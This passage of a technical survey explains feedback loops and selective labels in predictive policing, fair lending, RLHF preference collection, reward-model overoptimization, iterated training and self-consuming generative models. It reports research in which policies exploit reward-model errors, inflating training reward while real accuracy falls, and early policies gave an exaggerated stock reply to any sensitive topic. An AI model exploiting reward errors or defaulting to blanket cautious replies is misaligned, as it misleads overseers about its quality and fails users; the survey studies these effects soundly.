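This correction requires overlap, which the urn model has only because the officer chooses areas at random. It also discards most of the data, 82 of the 100 records in the example.

### How well the urn describes real policing

Developers of policing software object that the urn model does not reflect how their systems work. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) summarize the objections in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. PredPol's developer says the software uses neither arrests nor drug offences, and relies on crimes such as burglary that victims usually report. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols deter crime, as they are supposed to, sending more of them to an area could reduce the number of new records there.

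A randomized trial in Los Angeles offers some support for the developers. Each day between 2011 and 2013, officers in three police divisions received a map of 20 small target areas chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst. The algorithm used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic make-up of arrests between days when the algorithm chose the areas and days when an analyst did. Arrests were about twice as common in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts', but no more common relative to the amount of crime.

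The trial compared the algorithm with analysts, so it could not show whether arrests were biased under both. Because the algorithm did not take arrests as an input, the trial also did not test the loop in the urn model. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be justified if a system uses arrests or crimes that police have discretion over.

Relying on victims' reports removes the direct link to patrols, but the reports are selective too. Suppose two areas each have 100 burglaries, and residents report 60 in one and 30 in the other. The records show twice as many burglaries in the first area. The urn correction can't fix this because it only adjusts for where police went. Akpinar and colleagues simulated the problem using survey data on crime and reporting in Bogotá's districts. Predicted hot spots moved away from some high-crime districts where few victims reported crimes and towards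 districts with more reporting.

The loop can also occur without machine learning. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, used Baltimore crime records to compare PredPol's approach with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers where recent crimes cluster. Over 300 simulated days, patrols became more concentrated under both. PredPol was the most accurate method on average in seven of eight scenarios and usually the fairest, but its bias grew faster, so a longer run might have reversed the ranking. In some scenarios the extra patrols went to mostly White neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias can depend on the city and its records. The simulation treated recorded crimes as the full set of crimes, used one reporting rate for the whole city and left out deterrence.

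### Fairness over many rounds

Selective labels can also hide unfairness as it builds up. One common measure, *equality of opportunity*, compares groups by the chance that someone who would repay gets a loan. A lender that checks this using only accepted applicants will always find no disparity, because everyone in its sample got a loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, study how to control the true disparity when decisions also change people's future prospects.

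An obvious approach is to predict the missing outcomes and measure fairness on the completed records. This introduces an error that depends on how many people the lender refuses. If the measure is the difference between two groups in the share who would repay, then

measured disparity = true disparity + (r₁ · e₁ − r₀ · e₀)

where r is a group's rejection rate and e is the average prediction error among its refused applicants. Suppose the predictions are 10 points too low for refused applicants in both groups. If the lender refuses 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, the error lowers group 1's overall figure by 6 points and group 0's by 2. Two equally creditworthy groups then appear 4 points apart. An algorithm that minimizes the measured disparity may even learn to exploit such errors instead of treating people more equally.

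SELLF is a version of PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. It penalizes measured disparity and policies whose refused applicants differ greatly from those accepted so far. The second penalty encourages the lender to accept a wider range of people, which makes predictions about those it refuses more reliable.

In the lending simulation, each lender starts with 1,000 units of money. A borrower's credit score rises by one point after repayment and falls by one after default, while a refused applicant's score stays the same. A lender that wrongly refuses an applicant therefore doesn't learn that they would have repaid, and the applicant loses the chance to improve their score. The simulation measures disparity in equality of opportunity.

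| Method | Average disparity | Money at the end |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring fairness | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| POCAR, a fairness method, using accepted cases | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| POCAR with every outcome | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |

The fairness method was almost useless when it had data only on accepted cases, because the disparity it was trying to reduce always appeared to be zero. SELLF did slightly better than the fairness method did with full outcomes, but it earned about 60% less profit than the lender that ignored fairness.

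SELLF's guarantees require overlap, meaning that every applicant has some chance of acceptance, though that chance can come from any earlier policy. To see what happens without overlap, Valdrighi and colleagues tested a version that refuses anyone whose chance of acceptance is below 25%. In the lending simulation, its disparity was 0.05, which met the target. No method met that target in a simulation of admissions to an exam-preparation course, where the disparity was in the share of each group who would pass the exam. SELLF's disparity there was 0.12, while the version with the cut-off had 0.14, only slightly better than PPO's 0.15.

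## Preference data sampled from the model being trained

A lender can overlook good applicants because those who fall below its threshold can't build a repayment record. A chatbot developer can overlook good responses in much the same way, because the current policy determines which responses judges compare.

Suppose a policy answers a prompt with response type A 70% of the time, B 29% and C 1%. The developer draws 1,000 pairs of responses independently. The chance that a pair contains at least one C is 1 − 0.99², or just under 2%, so about 20 of the pairs should include one.

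Suppose C is the best type, and judges would choose it over either of the others 60% of the time. With only 20 comparisons, C still has about a 13% chance of losing more than half. The reward model would then probably score C too low, and training would make C rarer. If C falls to 0.1% of responses, only about 2 of the next 1,000 pairs will include it.

| Chance of C per response | Expected pairs with a C, out of 1,000 | Chance that no pair has one | Pairs needed to expect 20 with a C |
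|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | Almost zero | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 14% | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 82% | 100,000 |

A small scoring error can cause a drop like this. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(R(a)/β). If β is 0.05 and C scores 0.115 points below A and B, C becomes about ten times rarer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the same gap means C would lose only about 53% of its comparisons with A or B.

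When the reward model overrates a type of response, training makes that type more common instead. Suppose training raises an overrated type, B, from 29% to 60% of responses. About 480 of the next 1,000 pairs will then compare B with another type, so a reward model trained on the new verdicts will probably correct the mistake. Lenders similarly see whether the loans they approved are repaid, but not whether the loans they refused would have been.

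### Where the parallel with lending breaks down

A developer can collect a label for any response. It can ask a person to write a C, sample one from another model, or add an exploration bonus that makes the policy try unfamiliar responses. Showing a judge a bad response takes only a little of the judge's time, whereas a lender that experiments by lending to an applicant it would have refused may lose the whole loan. But the developer has to suspect that C is worth testing again, and it can't learn that from the preference data.

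Unlike a fixed lending threshold, a language model gives every response some chance of being observed, and a KL penalty limits how rare a response can become. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ideal policy makes no response more than exp(1/β) times rarer than under the reference policy. With β = 1, that factor is 2.7, so C could not fall below about 0.37%. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and C could fall to one response in 2.2 million.

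Wu and colleagues use this limit to prove that a developer can learn efficiently without exploration bonuses. The policy's total shortfall grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. However, the bound on the shortfall contains the factor exp(1/β), so it is too loose to be useful when the penalty is weak. Their algorithm also draws one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. In the example, this would keep a C in about 10 of every 1,000 pairs, however rare C became in the current policy. A developer who draws both responses from the current policy doesn't have that safeguard.

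Another difference is that judges may still give the same verdict on any particular pair after the policy changes. If so, only the mix of pairs shifts, and by Hardt's argument about common support, this shift would not matter with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model.

In practice, data are limited, as with the 20 comparisons involving C. A reward model may also be too simple to match human preferences everywhere. Suppose the quality of a response depends only on its length, and the old policy almost always writes either 100 or 200 words. If people prefer the 200-word responses, a reward model that can fit only a straight line will learn that longer is better.

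| Length in words | True quality | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 6 |
| 200 | 9 | 9 |
| 300 | 10 | 12 |
| 600 | 1 | 21 |

Collecting more responses from the old policy would barely change the line, because 600-word responses would still be a tiny share of the data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that in such cases the best fit to an old policy's responses is generally not the best fit to a new policy's, even with unlimited data.

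### How well the data cover a new policy

The *coverage coefficient* measures how poorly one policy's responses represent another's. If the reference policy generated the data and π is the policy of interest, the coefficient is

the largest value of π(a) / π_ref(a) over all prompts and responses

A high coefficient means poor coverage. In the example, a policy that gave C half the time would have a coefficient of 50, because the original policy gave C 1% of the time.

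The coefficient limits how much a reward model's errors can grow. Suppose the reward model has a mean squared error of 0.01 on the original policy's responses. If the original policy gives C 1% of the time, all of that error could come from C, with a squared error of 1 on C and 0 on A and B. For a policy that gives C half of the time, the mean squared error would be 0.5, 50 times as high. If the original policy had given C only 0.1% of the time, the error could have become 500 times as high.

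Coverage matters especially when a developer trains only on a fixed set of comparisons, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO has no separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly, making preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B about half of the time each and almost never gives response C, which could be gibberish. The data compare only A and B, and judges like them equally. DPO could produce a policy that gives A and B 30% of the time each and C 40% of the time. This policy would have the same DPO loss as the reference policy, because the loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B.

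RLHF is less prone to this because it samples fresh responses from the current policy during training. If C became common, it would appear in those samples and incur a large KL penalty. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this into a formal distinction. DPO's guarantee requires *global coverage*, meaning that the coefficient is limited for every policy. For RLHF with bounded scores, *local coverage* is enough, which means that the coefficient is limited for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. The guarantee then has the form

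shortfall from the best policy ≤ constant × coverage coefficient × √(reward model's mean squared error)

The fresh samples in this analysis have no new human labels and the reward model stays fixed, so the samples help by showing when the policy is drifting away from its data, not by correcting the reward model's mistakes. Song and colleagues tested this by adding a KL penalty, computed on fresh unlabelled responses, to DPO. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence from the reference policy fell from 69 to 49.

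A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee good coverage, because it is an average, while the coverage coefficient is a maximum. For example, if a policy gave 10% of its responses in a form that the reference policy produces once in 220,000 responses, its KL divergence would be below 1, but the coverage coefficient would be about 22,000.

Fresh labels can improve coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of DPO that collects new verdicts on the current policy's responses in each round. If the batches are large enough, each update moves the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch contains more of the responses the best policy would give. Cutting the error to a tenth with fixed data takes about 100 times as many comparisons in the worst case, while with fresh labels it takes a few more rounds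 of the same size.

These results assume that the training method can represent the best policy and that verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry formula. They also require large batches, because the first batch has to contain enough good responses to learn from. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in the worst case, no method that starts from the policy's own samples can avoid the heavy sampling needed to find a very rare best response.

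### Overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can be trained against a reward model before the policy gets worse. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter *gold* reward model instead to label the better response in 100,000 pairs. They then trained *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and optimized policies against the proxies. Because the gold model could score any response, they could check at each stage whether the policy's gold score was improving.

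They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With either method, the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas describe the curves:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d · (u − v · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (u − v · log d)

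Here u and v are constants fitted to each method's results. If u = 1 and v = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Choosing from 60,000 responses lowers the gold score to about 1.16, because the developer is more likely to pick a response that the proxy overrates. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, then checked it on up to 60,000.

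Larger proxies weakened the decline, and more data generally helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, in that it kept the policy from moving as far but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. The researchers warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

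Using a gold model in place of people makes the experiment affordable, but the gold model may make some of the same errors as the proxies, in which case the experiment will understate overoptimization. The experiment also can't detect problems that arise when a person's verdict differs from what that person wants.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

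Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data, which the 2022 formulas did not include. In their theory, the largest achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they can identify good responses only among those. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 responses is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million is only about 4.9 above. The theory implies that a developer should let K grow with log M. Doubling the data therefore supports only about 0.7 more KL divergence, and going further risks overoptimization.

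Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed √(log M) closely. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but either way the returns diminish sharply. All the comparisons came from one fixed policy, so the results show what more labels of the same kind can achieve, not what the developer would gain by labelling a newer policy's responses.

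### Reward-model accuracy as the policy changes

Developers often test reward models on benchmarks made of other models' responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that these benchmarks can be misleading, because RLHF applies the reward model only to the current policy's responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models built from a different model than the policy, or trained on different prompts, scored well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but produced weaker policies when used in PPO.

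Training with a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to compare pieces of creative writing, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test set than those that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the immediate-answer judge reached a higher peak score from the gold-standard model. In a separate test of one reasoning judge, an early version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

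The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less certain than those figures suggest. The gold model also answered immediately and came from the same model family, so it may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. When the researchers used a different judge model on a small sample, policies trained with immediate answers won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to show which kind of judge is better. A policy could also get a high gold score while producing very little variety. One of these policies began 94% of its stories with the same line. A developer who collected more pairs from a policy like that would learn little about other ways to begin a story.

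A judge can also become less reliable because the policy has improved. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 models as judges of answers from 15 models. The judges rejected far fewer of the wrong answers from stronger models, apparently because weaker models make more obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern in difficult mathematics, where GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all best at catching errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. A reward model that works well early in training may therefore miss more mistakes later, even if the policy isn't exploiting any particular weakness.

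Reward models don't always fail when the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with a judge whose scores estimated the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers compared the scores with an answer key for all 25,600 answers the policy generated over 100 training steps. The average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so the policy did not learn to inflate its scores.

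A run of 100 steps may be too short to rule out a later drop in performance. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained on mathematics with a fixed reward model did well until about step 120. Its accuracy on a standard test then fell from 58% to below 52%, while its average training reward rose to nearly 1, the maximum. Updating the reward model along with the policy prevented the collapse. The two experiments used different judges and training methods, so the number of steps may not explain their different results. Both also checked answers that are either right or wrong, which is easier than checking whether a reward model still agrees with people's preferences.

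*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a reward model ranked a changing policy's outputs. The policy proposes changes to how other language models are trained, and the reward model, a second language model, predicts how much each change would help. The reward model starts with records of 100 real experiments. Testing every proposal could cost more than $16 million, so training relies mostly on the predictions. When the records stayed fixed, the reward model eventually ranked the policy's new proposals worse than random guessing would. When the researchers regularly tested some new proposals and added the results to the records, the rankings stayed largely accurate.

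They ran the proposals with the highest predicted gains. This is an efficient way to find overrated proposals, which are the most likely to mislead training. But it doesn't solve the problem of response C, because a good proposal with a low predicted gain is never run.

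## Repeated rounds of preference collection and training

Developers rarely run RLHF only once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating both the preference data and the reward models. Round k of iterated RLHF has four steps:

1. The policy from round k − 1 writes two responses to each prompt.
2. A judge picks the better response in each pair.
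3. The developer trains a new reward model on these verdicts, often together with verdicts from earlier rounds.
4. The developer trains a policy against the new reward model, and that policy writes the responses for round k + 1.

Wolf and colleagues point out that repeated preference collection and training is a form of repeated retraining, with the reward model in the role of the deployed model. The developer refits the reward model every round, and a policy trained against the new reward model writes a different mix of responses. A reward model is performatively stable if it still best fits the verdicts on responses from a policy trained against it.

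A stable reward model can still be wrong. If it gives a low score to a certain kind of excellent response and the policy never writes one, raters will never produce a preference label that could correct the score.

Iterated RLHF may also never reach a stable reward model. The convergence theorem for repeated retraining requires that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Under the KL-penalty formula given earlier, a small β makes the ideal policy very sensitive to small changes in scores. If retraining changes the score gap between two responses by 0.001, their relative odds change by 2% when β is 0.05, but by a factor of about 22,000 when β is 0.0001, the value Wolf and colleagues use. Real training stops well short of the ideal policy, so the actual change would be smaller, but nothing guarantees that it is small enough to meet the theorem's condition.

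### What developers hoped fresh comparisons would fix

The AI company Anthropic used this method early on at large scale, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week and had crowdworkers talk to the new versions. Their reward models had become less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to having collected few responses good enough to earn such scores. A policy trained to score highly would produce more of these responses, and comparing them would teach the next reward model to distinguish very good responses from good ones.

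The researchers tested this with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One came entirely from early models. The other drew equally on three sources: those early-model comparisons, comparisons of responses that an early reward model had chosen as the best of several, and comparisons from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the benefit did not come only from having more data.

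The new comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of pairs from the early models but only 67% of pairs from the weekly rounds, where both responses tended to be good.

Bai and colleagues worried that RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, so each round might collect a narrower range of data. To limit this, they had crowdworkers talk to several versions of the policy at once, each saved at a different stage of training.

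The instructions to crowdworkers also left a gap in the data. In conversations meant to provoke harmful behaviour, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses, and the conversation continued from there. After the first exchange, the data therefore had few examples of a skilful response to a harmful request. Some early policies learned to give the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as telling any user who expressed displeasure to seek therapy. More rounds under the same instructions would not have filled this gap.

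Reward models can go out of date quickly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes repeated training of chat models in production. Guessing would predict 50% of annotators' verdicts correctly, and its reward models predicted only about 55–60% in later batches of one kind of chat data and 50–55% in another. Accuracy on a batch improved once the developers added that batch to the training data. The instructions to annotators stayed largely the same, so changes to them probably don't explain the low accuracy. Part of the reason may be that later pairs are closer in quality, as in Anthropic's data.

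### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues tested what a developer should carry over from one round to the next. They used prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of 52,000 instructions for simulating RLHF. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges.

Each round used preference judgments on responses to 1,000 prompts, followed by 6,000 steps of PPO. The researchers ran four rounds and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds, though one had only four. Every 300 steps, they measured the policy's gold score on 2,000 held-out prompts.

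| What carries over | Options tested | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only; all rounds; a sample from all rounds, the size of one round | Keeping all rounds was best, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |
| Reward models | Latest only; average score; lowest score; average of the models' parameters | Averaging gave no clear gain over the latest model at the smaller size |
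| Starting policy | Original policy; latest policy; a blend of the last round's starting and finished policies | Starting from the original policy was most reliable |

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original policy passed about 200. When each round started from the original policy, fourth-round policies kept a positive gold score even at high divergences, regardless of how the researchers combined the comparisons. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores also narrowed from round to round. Gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

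Keeping all comparisons probably helps largely because it provides more data. By round four, the reward model trained on all comparisons had 4,000, while the others had 1,000. Training on 1,000 comparisons sampled from all four rounds worked only slightly better than training on the latest 1,000, so variety alone helped little. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. That threshold may not apply to these models, but it suggests that the first round had too little data. To isolate the benefit of fresh responses, a developer would need to compare these results with those from a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's responses.

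Training on old comparisons may also prevent old mistakes from returning. Each round's reward model starts from the same untrained state. If it learns only from the latest responses, its training data may not include the bad responses that the policy has stopped giving, and it could score them highly again.

Policies that started each round from the latest policy overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Their responses had also become less varied, which gives further training fewer different responses to learn from. With the blended start, results improved steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover. Starting from the original policy avoids carrying over the last policy's problems but also discards any progress it made.

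Larger reward models, with 160 million parameters, changed some of these results. Using the average or lowest score from all the reward models nearly matched keeping all comparisons, and the blended start also improved.

All of these results depend on a fixed gold model, which would label a pair the same way in round four as in round one. People, however, may raise their standards after seeing better answers, or come to like a style because they see it often. The experiment shows that a reward model can get closer to fixed preferences, but it does not test whether a reward model could keep up with preferences that the policy is changing.

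### When fresh verdicts reinforce a mistake

Even with a fixed judge, new rounds don't always correct the reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study a failure in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and the resulting data reinforce them. They trace it to the way standard training treats the reward model as fixed, even though the policy's responses will help train the next one. A policy that allowed for this would maximize

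current score + effect of the response on the next reward model's scores

The second term tends to be negative for a response the reward model overrates, because a judge's verdict would lower its score. Standard training omits this term.

In the simulations, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the judge's preferences. Correcting one mistake in such a model can create another. In the earlier example of response length, a straight-line reward model that overrates 600-word answers can lower their score only by also changing the scores of shorter ones. In a simulation with a small neural network, the standard policy first moved towards the best response and then drifted away. A larger reward model could substantially improve the result.

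The proposed correction, *foresighted policy optimization*, adds an estimate of the missing term to the score. One version needs no extra verdicts. It assumes that if the last retraining lowered a response's score, the score is still too high.

Gauthier and colleagues tested the correction on a language model with 1 billion parameters and a simulated judge, training only the final layer of the reward model. Another language model compared answers to 817 questions and rated the corrected policy better on 242 and the standard policy better on 201, with 374 ties. A version that used the simulated judge when selecting responses to train on won by 440 to 256, but standard training did not have that information. Without it, the correction produced only a small gain, in a setting where the reward model could learn only a limited amount.

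### How coverage improves from round to round

In a more optimistic theoretical result from January 2026, Kim and colleagues show that repeated rounds of DPO can improve coverage even without deliberate exploration.

Let r_k be the distance between the policy's parameters after k rounds and those of the best policy. C(r) is a version of the coverage coefficient, taken at its worst over all policies within distance r of the best one. With n comparisons in each round, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantee has the form

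r_{k+1} ≈ √(C(r_k) / n)

A smaller distance means better coverage, which makes the next distance smaller. For example, suppose C(r) = exp(2r), an upper bound from the paper, and the policy starts at a distance of 3. With 100 comparisons per round, the distance falls to 2.0, 0.75, 0.21 and 0.12 over four rounds. Reaching 0.12 this way takes 400 comparisons, versus about 26,500 if they all came from the original policy.

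With 25 comparisons a round, the formula gives a distance of 4.0 after the first round, which is worse than the starting point. The theory therefore guarantees progress only if each batch is large enough to make up for the original policy's poor coverage.

The fast progress also ends. In the example, the distance settles at about 0.11 however many rounds follow, because each round still has only 100 noisy verdicts. Reducing it to a tenth would take batches about 100 times as large. In general, getting within a distance ε of the best policy takes about C/ε² comparisons from the original policy, where C is its coverage coefficient. With fresh rounds, the total is roughly the larger of C · log(R/ε) and R²/ε², where R is the largest starting distance allowed. Fresh rounds therefore help most when the original policy's coverage is poor.

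Besides requiring that the best policy is within reach and that verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the theory makes several assumptions:

- Every policy reweights the original one using a fixed list of features. Real language models also change their features during training.
- The best policy's responses vary in every feature, so verdicts on them are informative about all of the parameters.
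- Coverage improves in a sufficiently regular way as the policy approaches the best one.
- The judge's preferences never change. If the judge is mistaken, the policy converges on the mistaken preferences.

In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 32.0% to 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. Training for three passes over a fixed dataset raised it to 41.3%. A fixed reward model supplied the preference labels, but each repeated round needed new labels, so the comparison again doesn't separate the effect of fresher data from the effect of more data.

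The result of repeated training also depends on which policy the KL penalty uses as its reference. If every round uses the original policy, π₀, the ideal policy stays the same as long as the reward model does. If each round uses the previous round's policy instead, the ideal policy after K rounds with the same reward model is proportional to π₀(a) · exp(K · R(a)/β), which is the same as dividing β by K. As K grows, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring response.

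Kim and colleagues found some sign of this with REBEL, a method that uses the previous policy as its reference. Its adjusted win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. This is weak evidence because the drop is small and the strength of the penalty also varied during the first three rounds.

### Retraining on outputs that people select

People's choices can have the same compounding effect without a reward model. The image generator Midjourney shows a user four images for each request, and the user can ask for a larger version of a favourite. The public dataset JourneyDB contains these chosen images, and developers may train later models on such data. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study what happens when this cycle repeats and people's preferences stay the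 same.

Suppose a model produces two kinds of image, A and B, equally often. It shows people two images at a time, and when they see one of each they choose A 60% of the time. If p is the share of A among the model's images, its share among the chosen ones is

p + 0.2 · p · (1 − p)

The next model learns to produce A in that proportion. The table compares training only on chosen images with training on a half-and-half mix of chosen images and outside data. A and B are equally common in the outside data.

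| Round | Share of A, chosen images only | Share of A, half outside data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 53% |
| 5 | 74% | 55% |
| 10 | 89% | 55% |
| 20 | 99% | 55% |

When the model is trained only on the chosen images, B almost disappears, even though people still choose it 40% of the time when they see both. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model ends up producing only the highest-scoring kinds of output it could produce at the start. The average score rises fastest when scores vary widely, and the variation eventually vanishes.

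When people choose from a very large number of outputs, t rounds of this process are equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/t. So each round weakens the effective KL penalty, as happens when a developer repeatedly replaces the reference policy.

Outside data acts like a lasting KL penalty. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of the outside data if chosen outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of options people choose from (so less than a quarter with four options).

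The researchers also ran the process on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a classifier instead of people selecting the images. When selection favoured images that looked like aeroplanes, the model produced almost nothing else within ten rounds. When selection favoured images the classifier was confident about, whatever their class, the class proportions still became steadily less equal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Mixing in real photographs kept the proportions roughly equal while the average score still rose.

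Outside data gives less protection if some people choose maliciously. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), real photographs pulled the model back towards the real mix of classes, but a limited number of them did not undo the effect of malicious choices.

### When preferences change along with the model

People's tastes may also shift towards what a model shows them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add this shift to Ferbach's model. They cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated AI assistant changed people's views. In their model, people choose outputs whose features match their current preferences, and the developer retrains on those choices. People's preferences then move a fixed fraction of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs.

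Suppose people initially like A and B equally, but the model produces A 55% of the time. If their preferences stayed fixed, A's share would stay at 55%. But if seeing more of A makes people prefer it, they choose it more often, and the next model produces more of it. Eventually the model produces only A, and people prefer A. If the model had started with 55% B, it would have ended up producing only B, and people would prefer B. In both cases people prefer what the final model produces, so checking whether they like the outputs would not reveal that the starting mix had determined the result.

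Wei and colleagues prove that, without outside data, any output with distinctive features can take over in this way if it has a large enough initial lead. With enough outside data, the model and people's preferences instead converge on a single outcome, wherever they start. That outcome need not match people's original preferences, because it depends on which outside data the developer uses.

The proof requires outside data to make up more than five-sixths of the training set, even if people choose almost at random. The experiments instead assume that people are about 150 times as likely to pick an output that scores one point higher. In that case, the proof would allow only about one chosen output in ten billion training examples. The experiments used 10%, so the theorem doesn't explain their results.

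In those experiments, again on CIFAR-10, simulated users who initially liked aeroplanes drove the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and users who initially liked cats drove the model towards cats. But preferences moved by only 1% a round, so the original preferences still had 82% of the weight at the end. Ferbach's theory of fixed preferences would have predicted much the same collapse. Wei and colleagues also tried other rates, which mainly affected how fast preferences moved.

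When real photographs made up 90% of the training data, both groups of users ended up with classes of nearly equal size. Much of this stability is due to arithmetic, because if 90% of the data is spread evenly over ten classes, each class makes up between 9% and 19% of the whole, whatever users choose.

A developer can use the same arithmetic to protect particular kinds of output. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks to each account for at least 8% of the images, and they assigned each class a hypothetical collection cost. With outside data spread evenly across classes, all four fell short when half of the training set was outside data and reached the target when 80% was, at a cost of 65,600. A mix targeted at the four classes needed only 33% outside data, at a cost of about 44,000. Each protected class has to make up about 24% of that outside data, which supplies the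 required 8% even if users never choose that class.

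## Feedback from the users of a deployed model

Paid judges normally rate every pair of responses they receive. Once a product is in use, its developer can also learn from what users do, such as accepting suggested code or pressing a thumbs-up button. This feedback costs little and comes from the people the product is meant for, but most users don't give any.

A response passes through three filters before it can affect the next model. The current model has to show it to someone, that person has to react, and the developer has to keep the record. The propensity is therefore a product of three probabilities:

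P(label enters training) = P(shown) × P(user reacts | shown) × P(record kept | user reacts)

The developer can often use the model itself to calculate the probability that it produces a given response. The probability that a user reacts to the response is harder to estimate, because whether people react usually depends on what they think of it, so the labels are missing not at random. The probability that the record is kept depends on the developer's rules for discarding data, and a change in the model's behaviour can change which records those rules remove.

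In an invented example, a chatbot comments on 10,000 business plans, criticizing 2,000 and praising 8,000. Users find the criticism useful slightly more often than the praise. But only 1% of those who find the criticism useful press thumbs up, and 4% of those who find it unhelpful press thumbs down. For praise, 3% of those who find it useful press thumbs up, and 1% of the others press thumbs down.

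| | Criticism | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Responses shown | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Users who found it useful | 1,400 (70%) | 4,800 (60%) |
| Thumbs up | 14 | 144 |
| Thumbs down | 24 | 32 |
| Thumbs up as a share of reactions | 37% | 82% |

A reward model trained on these reactions would strongly favour praise. Collecting ten times as many would not change the percentages.

### Code suggestions that stay hidden

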